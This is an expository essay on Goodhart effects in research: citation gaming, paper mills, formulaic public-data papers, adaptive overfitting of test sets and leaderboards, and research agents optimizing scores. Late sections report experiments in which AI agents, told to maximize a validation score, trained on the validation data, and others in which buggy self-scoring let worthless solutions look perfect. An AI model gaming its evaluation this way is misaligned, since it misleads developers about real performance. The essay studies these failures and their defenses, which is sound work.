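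The authors conclude that strategic citing was the most likely cause, through self-citation, citation clubs or both. Social Science Space's *How Bibliometrics Incentivize Self-Citation* (2020) makes the same argument. It concedes that there is no direct evidence against one rival explanation, but calls that explanation very implausible given the size and timing of the change. We cannot identify strategic citations from national totals, but the individual-level results make the case considerably more convincing.

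Citing papers to pass a threshold is an adversarial Goodhart effect. The Italian studies show that citations became a less reliable measure, but not that Italian scientists did worse research. Showing that would require evidence about the research itself.

### China: cash for indexed papers

Chinese universities gave authors a much more direct incentive by paying them cash for papers. *Publish or Impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined 168 policy documents from 100 universities. Rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper in a journal indexed by the citation database Web of Science. In 2016 the average reward was about $44,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* and just under $1,000 for one in the large open-access journal *PLOS ONE*.

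Unlike the Australian formula, these payments took account of a journal's standing, but authors could still earn more without doing better research. At $1,000 per paper, splitting one study into three papers triples the reward. Submitting a paper takes little effort, and a 1% chance of a $44,000 payment is worth $440 on average, so an author may send an unsuitable paper to a famous journal. Both are causal Goodhart effects. Some authors also bought fraudulent papers, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect.

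*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) found that, across countries, cash bonuses were associated with more submissions to *Science* but not with a matching increase in accepted papers, which is consistent with the second calculation. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* notes that the study considered few alternative explanations and could not test for causality.

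China's total output is even harder to interpret, because the number of papers by Chinese scientists, research spending and the number of researchers all grew enormously during the years of cash rewards. The same review considers an effect of the rewards plausible because the incentive was so direct, but notes that nobody has ruled out other explanations.

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying authors for individual papers and to stop using paper counts and impact factors as a direct basis for hiring and promotion. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent papers.) Maryam Sayab, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, describes the policies as a ban on such targets in hiring and funding decisions.

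The effect of the instructions is hard to measure because they applied to the whole country at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and arrived just as the pandemic was closing laboratories. The continued growth in China's output of indexed papers does not show that the policy failed, because research spending has also grown and universities can stop paying cash while still favoring prolific authors for promotion. A convincing study would need to compare universities that had paid large rewards with those that had paid little or nothing, and examine paper splitting, journal choice and citation patterns as well as total output.

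### The same trends worldwide

Researchers in countries without a national formula also face these pressures. Sayab reports that about 40% of universities in the United States and Canada mention impact factors in their promotion policies. In a large analysis of publications, summarized in The Gradient, Fire and Guestrin show how scientific publishing has changed over the long run.

The number of papers published each year rose from about 174,000 in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Papers became shorter, while their titles, abstracts and author lists became longer. Researchers cited their own work more and published faster early in their careers. Most of the changes in how papers are written correlated with higher citation counts.

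Fire sees this as support for Goodhart's law. The trends fit that interpretation, but they have other possible causes. For example, larger experiments need larger teams, and researchers who have published more have more of their own papers to cite. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate these causes from the pursuit of better scores.

The meaning of a score can change. Reference lists grew longer, and each reference adds a citation to the work it lists, so citation counts can rise without any paper becoming more useful. Journal rankings have a similar problem. In 2017, the "top-quarter" label covered over 53% of the AI papers published in ranked journals, which is possible because top journals publish more papers than the others.

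Journals also manipulate citations. In 2024, Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, suppressed those of 17 journals for excessive self-citation or for citation stacking, in which journals direct citations to each other. It had suppressed four the year before. Sayab attributes the increase partly to stricter policing.

### How methods can get worse when nobody cheats

In the examples so far, researchers or institutions have responded to a reward. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show that methods can deteriorate even if no one responds deliberately, as long as productive laboratories survive and others copy them.

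In their computer model, each laboratory has a statistical power W, the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and a level of effort e from 1 to 100. Its false positive rate, the probability that it reports an effect that does not exist, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e).

More effort (e) reduces false positives but takes time, so a laboratory starts a new study in each round with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. The laboratories begin with statistical power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives the conventional false positive rate of 5%.

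After each round, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Laboratories that put in less effort publish more, so their methods spread even though no laboratory chooses to be careless.

When power stays fixed and effort can evolve, effort falls toward its minimum. The formulas show what this does to a laboratory's output:

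| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Published findings per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 68 |
| True findings among them | 5 | 8 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It also produces more true findings, because it runs more studies, but a reader cannot easily tell them from the false ones. An evaluator who counted only publications, or only true discoveries, would prefer the careless laboratory.

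This starts as a regressional failure, because the laboratories with the most publications include some whose errors inflate their counts. Repeated copying then makes it extremal by moving the whole population to a level of effort at which a publication is weak evidence that its claim is true. A developer applies the same kind of selection by basing the next version of a research agent on those with the most accepted papers, but a generation may last days instead of an academic career.

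Smaldino and McElreath also tested replication as a remedy. Laboratories could repeat published studies, and a laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had gained from a new finding if that finding failed to replicate. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, because careless laboratories that escaped detection still had more credit than their careful competitors, and others copied them.

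The result depends on the model's assumptions that readers cannot learn to distrust a laboratory by examining its methods and that institutions cannot reward care directly. Real scientists do both, at least sometimes. For evidence from actual research, Smaldino and McElreath looked at 44 reviews of statistical power in the behavioral sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and had not improved, despite repeated calls for larger studies. This suggests that the incentives did little to favor better methods, but the model predicts a steady decline in quality, and power stayed low instead of steadily falling.

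## Paper mills and papers made only to be accepted

A paper mill is a business that sells low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to people who need publications. It deliberately writes papers to get past a journal's checks, and it gets paid whether or not they contribute anything to knowledge. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, by contrast, laboratories drifted toward careless methods without anyone intending it.

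### How the business works

*How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes scientists who ghost-write papers for customers seeking promotion. Publication targets like those in China help create this demand. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) describes a division of labor in which paper mills produce the research, brokers sell authorship, and predatory publishers print papers without adequate review.

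Paper mills can produce papers cheaply by reusing templates. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that the metascientist James Heathers found the same few errors in about 200 papers. For example, several mentioned "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes", which is not a standard term. Heathers suspects that a mill sold variants of a single paper. A common source seems likely, but the errors alone are not enough to establish whether anyone sold the papers, or who did.

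A paper mill's customer needs an accepted paper, so the product only has to pass peer review. Reviewers usually see the text, tables and images, and they trust that the experiments happened, so a fabricated paper that looks ordinary can pass. A dull result is arguably safer for the mill than an exciting one, because fewer people will try to reproduce it.

### Editors who let the papers in

Mills can avoid even this check if an editor cooperates. The best-known case involves Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi published many special issues, which are collections on one topic run by guest editors. In September 2022 it announced it would retract 511 papers after finding reviewers and editors who had coordinated to manipulate peer review. In 2023 it retracted more than 8,000.

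In its standard retraction notice, Hindawi says it found one or more signs of manipulation in the article, from a list that includes incoherent text, inappropriate citations, research outside the journal's scope and compromised peer review. It does not specify which signs it found, and it says it did not investigate whether the authors knew about the manipulation or took part in it. Some authors may have bought their papers, while others may have sent honest work to a corrupt special issue, so we cannot treat the total number of retractions as a count of paper-mill products.

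*A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) summarizes a broader investigation that Richardson and his colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They examined patterns in submissions, peer review and duplicated images across a set of journals and conference proceedings. Some journals name the editor who handled each article, so it is possible to check whether retractions cluster around particular editors. At *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of the editors had handled 30.2% of the retracted articles. Busy editors will handle more bad papers, but if bad papers were spread evenly, these editors would account for only about 2.5% of retractions even if they were ten times as busy as average.

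If papers by apparently unrelated authors contain the same image, they may share a producer, and investigators can link many such papers into a network. The study also found that brokers could place articles in chosen journals on demand. EASE's *Fraudulent publication growth is outpacing legitimate science* (2025) notes that these brokers adapt well to attempts to stop them, which is typical of an adversarial Goodhart effect.

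### How fast the problem is growing

To measure the growth of paper mills' output, Richardson and his colleagues combined dozens of smaller collections of articles that experts had labeled as likely mill products. According to *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, the number of these suspected papers published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubled every 15 years. At those rates, the annual number of suspected papers quadruples in three years, while the total number of articles grows by about 15%.

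The comparison is imprecise. Richardson acknowledges that the combined collection is biased across fields and over time, and that researchers have no standard definition of a paper mill. If investigators look harder at recent papers, they will find more suspicious ones even when the true rate of fraud has not changed. But some mills may have become better at hiding, and investigators can only count what they detect. The gap between the two growth rates is large enough that a real increase seems likely, but we should not project a doubling time of 1.5 years far into the future.

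Estimates of the total number of fake papers are even less certain. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* reports that around 55,000 papers have been retracted to date, for any reason, and cites estimates that as many as several hundred thousand fake papers may be in circulation. Using a statistical model of how quickly suspicious papers are discovered, Richardson's team estimated that the true number of paper mill products may be 100 times the number identified so far (The New York Times, 2025).

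### One variable, one disease, one paper

A paper based entirely on real data can pass review and still add little to knowledge. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of people across the United States. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages automate much of the analysis. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that respected public data can give a paper "instant credibility".

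*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 NHANES papers from the previous decade that linked a single predictor to a single health condition. An average of about four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. Health research using large databases was also growing, but not nearly fast enough to explain this increase.

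Most of the papers used the same method. The authors picked a predictor and a condition, such as vitamin D and depression. They adjusted for a few standard factors, such as age, sex and smoking, and reported how strongly the predictor was associated with the odds of having the condition. To write another paper, they could change either variable or swap the two.

A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if no real association existed. A team that tests 28 predictors of depression should correct for having had 28 chances to find a significant result, but if 28 teams each publish a paper on one predictor, none of them makes the correction.

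Suchak and colleagues found exactly 28 such studies of depression and applied the correction themselves, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. This ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates, for the result at rank k,

corrected p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k,

where m is the number of tests. (A further small adjustment keeps the corrected values in order.) For m = 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The study of muscle mass reported p = 0.008 and tied for the 15th-smallest value, so its corrected p-value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or about 0.059. It no longer counts as significant.

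| Predictor of depression | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (2022 paper) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Physical activity (2024 paper) | 0.032 | 0.153 |
| Vitamin D in the blood | 0.032 | 0.153 |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.173 |

Thirteen of the 28 associations survived. Suchak and colleagues did not test the other conditions, so we cannot assume that the same share of all 341 papers would fail.

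The right number of tests is also debatable. The count of 28 includes only published findings, and researchers may have tried many other predictors without success. The latest survey contained over 700 variables. If someone tested 700 predictors unrelated to depression, about 35 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, but fewer than one would have a p-value below 0.001. Twelve of the published results did, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. They could still reflect some other factor that affects both the predictor and depression.

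Researchers who choose which years to analyze get more chances to find a significant result. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available data. Two of the 14 studied the measure's link with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had relevant data from 1999 to 2020. There may be innocent reasons for these choices, but the authors gave no justification that would let a reader check.

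These are regressional failures, because a rule of publishing significant results favors those that are significant by chance. They can occur without a paper mill. Suchak and colleagues say they are not attributing individual papers to mills, and that many of the associations remain of interest. They found that only 2 of 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author in China, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 to 2024. Publication incentives and small groups that learned to produce these papers in bulk may have contributed to this change.

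### Duplicates, new datasets and a suspicious rise in citations

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same predictor and outcome as another paper, with only minor differences in the people or years included. The number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Six papers published within a year reported on the same link between kidney disease and a diet and lifestyle score.

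The researchers also tested how easy it was to make such duplicates. Three of them used language models to rewrite published papers and altered the numbers to mimic a slightly different sample, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism detector found no single source that accounted for more than 5% of the text in any of the three rewritten papers, so none would have raised the usual warning. Three papers are too few to estimate reliably how often such copies evade detection, but they show that the detector can miss a copied study if the wording is new.

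Duplication can also distort citation counts. Three of the papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues counted 30 citations to the three simple papers and two to the thorough one. The comparison does not adjust for the papers' ages, but someone choosing between the analyses by citation count would pick a less thorough one.

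The number of papers using other datasets has grown similarly. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns* (January 2026), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues reported that publications using CDC WONDER, a public collection of American health data, rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors rose from two to eight. All 40 papers in a random sample used the same statistical method and software and had almost identical limitations sections, although their author lists were completely different. Some may have come from training courses that teach a template. Maupin and colleagues also suggest that paper mills may have moved to CDC WONDER because some publishers had become stricter about other open datasets.

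The researcher Peter Degen and his colleagues found a similar trend when their paper on a statistical method for projecting disease rates suddenly gained citations from Chinese authors. The citing papers used the Global Burden of Disease database, which contains estimates of illness and death around the world. For their report, *Paper mill or paper mine?*, the team examined 713 articles for software versions, shared code and declared use of AI, and compared the figures in 180.

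They concluded that no specific mill was driving the increase. Many of the articles seemed to come from independent authors using shared resources. One possible source was a company in Guangzhou that sells software combining AI writing tools with ready-made analyses of public databases. The team could not determine who used it, because more than 99% of the authors did not publish their code.

Degen's team did not try to inflate their citations, and the citing authors may have had no interest in doing so. If a popular tool includes a method and its reference, every paper made with the tool adds a citation. The count then reflects how much people use the method, but 500 near-copies raise it as much as 500 useful applications.

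### What carries over to automated research

The most obvious similarity between paper mills and automated research is that both make papers cheaper to produce. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is approaching zero while peer review remains expensive. A research agent that produces honest but unimportant papers creates the same imbalance, because reviewers have to read a formulaic paper before they can reject it, regardless of why it was written.

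When papers take little effort to produce, it is also easy to search for results that will pass review. Suppose developers give an agent the NHANES data and reward it for significant associations. The papers that Suchak and colleagues reviewed covered 138 health conditions. Testing 700 variables against each condition takes 96,600 tests, and if no real associations existed, about 4,830 would still be significant at the 5% level. The agent could report each one with real data and correct statistics. A reviewer who saw only one paper would have no reason to object, and nobody would have checked how many tests the agent ran to get the result.

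Journals also skip much easier checks. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers. The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of affected cases. The auditors suspect language models are the main cause but do not rule out others, including mills. An author who doesn't check a model's references can include fabricated ones without meaning to deceive anyone.

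Paper mills and optimizers differ in intent. A mill knows that it is selling a fake, hides the evidence, and looks for another way to get papers accepted when a journal blocks the old one. An optimizer may simply keep whatever scores well. Its developers usually want real discoveries, so they have a reason to fix a bad measure that a mill would exploit. Retractions and bans may deter a mill's customers, but they will not improve an agent unless its developers change what they reward.

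If the agent's logs are complete, its developers also know that it ran 96,600 tests and can correct for all of them. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value below about five in ten million to count as significant. A journal editor who receives one of the resulting papers would see a single test and apply the threshold of 0.05.

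## Shared test sets queried thousands of times

Dividing a significance threshold by the number of tests works only if the agent fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. A hill-climbing agent instead uses each score on the held-out set to guide its next attempt, so the method it tries at step 500 depends on the 499 earlier scores. This can make the held-out set less reliable, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

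### How a held-out set loses its reliability

If a model's developers have never used a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, the model's score on that test will usually fall within a percentage point of its accuracy on new questions, because nothing about the model depends on which questions are in the test.

If developers score many models, some will be lucky. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k models that were all fixed in advance. With n test questions, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

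2k × e^(−2ε²n).

The largest likely error therefore grows very slowly with the number of models k, roughly as √(log k / n) for n questions. With 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models.

When a new model can depend on earlier scores, the bound no longer applies and the error can grow roughly as √(k / n). To see how, suppose 1,000 programs answer the 10,000 questions at random. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the highest is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 51.6%.

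Someone then uses the 1,000 scores to build another entry. They keep the answers of every program that scored above 50%, reverse the answers of those that scored below, and take a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, the programs are right on average 50.4% of the time on the test questions. For each of these questions, we expect 504 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority has a 60% chance of being right. On new questions the vote is right half the time, because every program is still guessing.

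| Random guessers | Luckiest guesser's score | Majority vote's score | Accuracy of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt describe a version of this attack that discards the below-average programs instead of reversing them, which would reach about 57% with 1,000 guessers. They simulated it under the rules of Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test set during a contest and uses a private part for the final ranking. In the simulation, the final entry scored far better than chance on the 4,000 public labels but about 50% on the 8,000 private ones. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which needs scores accurate only to about 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 labels.

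Serious researchers don't submit 1,000 random guesses, but an agent does something similar, without intending to cheat, when it tests 1,000 small, useless changes one at a time and then combines all those that raised its score.

### Revealing less about the test

Scores cause this problem by revealing information about the test labels, so one remedy is to reveal less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, which researchers can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the held-out score with random noise added.

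For example, if a model scores 81% in training and 80.6% on the held-out set, the researcher learns only that the training score is about right. If a later version scores 88% in training and 81% on the held-out set, the researcher might see 81.3%.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than n². Each time Thresholdout detects overfitting, it uses up part of a limited allowance, but questions that reveal no overfitting use very little of it.

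Thresholdout needs a training score, but participants in a competition submit only their predictions. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this setting. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the best score is 80.0% and the margin is half a point, the Ladder reports 80.0% for a submission that scores 80.3%. A submission that scores 80.7% sets a new record, which the Ladder rounds to 80.5%.

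With a suitable margin, the announced record is likely to stay within roughly (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the best submission so far, even if participants use all the feedback they get. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by 26%, whereas √(k / n) grows about 32-fold. The guarantee deliberately covers only the record, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can accurately score every submission in a sequence much longer than n² if each may depend on earlier scores.

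Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own margin, requiring a gain of at least one standard error over the previous best. The voting attack barely raised the scores it reported. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through it, the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can still severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant has several accounts, the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs 100 copies of an agent, each with its own record, effectively has 100 accounts. Blum and Hardt address this by comparing every submission with a single shared ranking, regardless of who sent it.

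### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Machine learning researchers mostly ignored these precautions and used the same public test sets for years. If the worst case were typical, their progress would have been largely illusory.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images. They followed the original procedures closely and scored existing models on the new images. If adaptive overfitting explained the models' progress, the models that did best on the old test sets should have lost much of their lead on the new ones.

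Accuracy fell on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. The fall therefore seems to reflect small differences between the old and new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, reached the same conclusion.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and private rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting in most of them, according to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

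*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. One team tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests with wide gaps between public and private scores. *MS MARCO* (2021) checked a search-engine benchmark against private queries, on which the public leader ranked third or fourth on average. This is weak evidence of overfitting because there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones.

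Researchers have proposed several reasons why overfitting is usually mild. Bertran and colleagues cite Mania and colleagues, who showed that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand similar models have far fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand independent guessers. They also cite Feldman and colleagues, who found that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit. Learning that a guess was wrong reveals the answer to a yes/no question but leaves 999 possibilities for an ImageNet picture. Blum and Hardt add that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

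Some of these reasons may apply less to agents. Similarity probably carries over, since copies of one language model are likely to propose similar methods. But many agents work on tasks with yes/no outcomes, and an agent can keep reacting to every small change in a score. A test set can also be much smaller than ImageNet's. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had an even chance of solving each task, we would expect the luckiest to score about 69%. Real entries resemble one another, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but even a few hundred attempts are a lot for 100 tasks.

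### What happens when research agents do the searching

Bertran and colleagues tested directly whether agents overfit. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude models work on eight machine learning tasks, including image classification, language modeling and training a reward model. Each agent searched for better methods using scores on a held-out validation set. The researchers then checked the results on a separate set whose scores the agents never saw.

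The two sets of scores stayed close on all eight tasks, over runs of up to several hundred attempts. The agents also did at least as well when the only feedback on each attempt was one bit, whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Most of the useful information was apparently in large differences between methods, which one bit is enough to reveal.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to bound the error. Suppose an agent makes at most 50 attempts, and seven of them set a new best score. The first attempt always counts as a record, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. The final model can depend on the validation set only through this pattern, so the bound for fixed models applies with k replaced by 14 million. With 5,000 examples, the seventh record score is within 4.7 points of the model's true accuracy at 95% confidence, and the first is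 within 2.4. A tighter calculation for the classification tasks cut these margins to 0.6–2.5 points. The observed gaps were 0–1.9 points.

They then tested whether the agents' methods could be described briefly. A language model summarized each successful method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a new agent with no access to the validation set tried to reproduce the result from the summary. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. A summary that short can specify a type of model and a training schedule but is too short to contain thousands of test labels.

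The results were very different when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. On some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, both of which reward memorization. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the separate set, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. New agents given a short summary could not reproduce these gains. Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, so it could be a useful test for overfitting. We cannot tell how much the access, the instructions and the data changes each contributed, because the researchers changed them together.

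The most widely discussed evidence that agents do overfit comes from *MLE-bench* (2024), which gives agents 75 past Kaggle competitions. It awards medals by comparing agents with human competitors on the private leaderboard, because Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit the public one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), a study led by Meta, ran several agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. The agents' validation scores kept improving, but their test scores leveled off and even declined slightly. Choosing final submissions by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

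Toledo and colleagues describe this as systematic overfitting. The figure somewhat overstates what a better choice could achieve, because picking the solution with the highest test score partly selects for luck on the test. It also doesn't show that the agents had adapted to their validation data, because the regressional effect alone would produce a gap.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, supports this simpler explanation. It first reproduced the problem by letting agents split the data and report their own scores. Some agents benefited from a lucky split. In other cases, a bug in the scoring code gave a worthless solution a perfect validation score, and the search then built on it. Rare, enormous errors like this make longer searches worse.

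They then fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels and calculated every score outside the agent's workspace. They used one hidden set to guide the search and another to make the final choice. On 30 competitions, agents with these controls beat 71.8% of human entries on average after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. Without the controls, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%.

Solutions chosen by the set that guided the search kept improving on the final test, which suggests that the agents were not adapting to that set's quirks. Choosing by the untouched set instead made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier "overfitting" was noise in the evaluation, although they warn that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power. Their experiment and the one by Bertran and colleagues both suggest that agents can safely make hundreds of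 attempts if they never see the labels or calculate their own scores, but neither tested hundreds of thousands of attempts. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 research tasks built by Bespoke Labs, gives agents validation scores for 24 hours but grades their progress on a hidden test.

### Gains smaller than the noise

A test set can still rank very different methods reliably but be useless for comparing nearly identical ones. Suppose two models give the same result on 9,600 of 10,000 questions. On the other 400, the new model is right 210 times and the old one 190 times. The new model leads by 0.2 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is √400 / 10,000, which is also 0.2 percentage points.

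A new model that is no better than the baseline has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least one standard error above it. If an agent compares 100 such models with the same baseline, about 16 will appear to improve on it by that much. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error, but many benchmarks are hard to enlarge.

Human competitors also finish too close together to be told apart on their test data. Blum and Hardt compared the leading public submission in the photo quality contest with the next nine, using the private data. Only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons.

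Comparisons between research agents are noisier still, because the same agent can produce very different results on different runs. *MLE-World* (2026) compares six search strategies on 17 Kaggle competitions, running each strategy three times per competition. That gives 51 submissions per strategy, so changing the outcome of one run moves a strategy's gold medal rate by 2 points. One strategy's gold medal rate was 9.8 points higher than another's, a difference of five medals, but its average percentile was 4.4 points lower. A developer who chose the metric after seeing these results could declare either strategy the winner. Twelve of the competitions produced no gold medals, and one with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the total.

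Even a real gain of 0.2 points may have little research value if it comes from a slightly better learning rate. But benchmarks may give agents little reason to try anything bolder. *FML-bench* (2026) ran six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks and found that a simple hill-climber nearly matched the best agent, which used tree search. The diversity of an agent's solutions was not significantly associated with its final score. The hill-climber did well mainly on tasks where improvements were easy to find. Another agent, which began exploring more widely when its progress stalled, beat all six, so exploration can also raise scores.

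### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can also optimize a leaderboard by choosing which scores the public sees. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to compare answers from two anonymous models. It converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the study's simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real Arena and found that this could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

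How misleading this is depends on why the chosen version scored well. If 10 identical models each received 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 10 points above the average. A gain of 100 points would require far fewer votes per model or real differences in how much users liked the versions. A defender of private testing could therefore argue that it mostly helps companies find the version people prefer, and that new votes after release will correct for luck.

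That defense works only if the Arena bases the published score on new votes, and it does not help companies that had no access to private testing. It also assumes that pleasing the Arena's users is the right goal. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. More votes would correct a lucky score, but they would still favor a model whose style appeals to voters.

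## Language models trained to propose ideas that will be cited

Citations accumulate slowly, so in 2026 two research teams each trained one language model to predict which ideas attract citations and a second to propose ideas that the first rates highly. Both teams report that the second model's ideas improved, but neither tried any of them out.

### Picking the more cited paper

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They measure impact by a paper's expected total citations. Their training data came from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A paper with 100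 citations, for example, could only be paired with one that had 70 or fewer. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. An answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of their best judge, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference is within the noise, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science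 papers, so the small judge matched a much more general model but did not clearly beat it.

They also tried the judge on papers and measures that it had not seen in training.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewer scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
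| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

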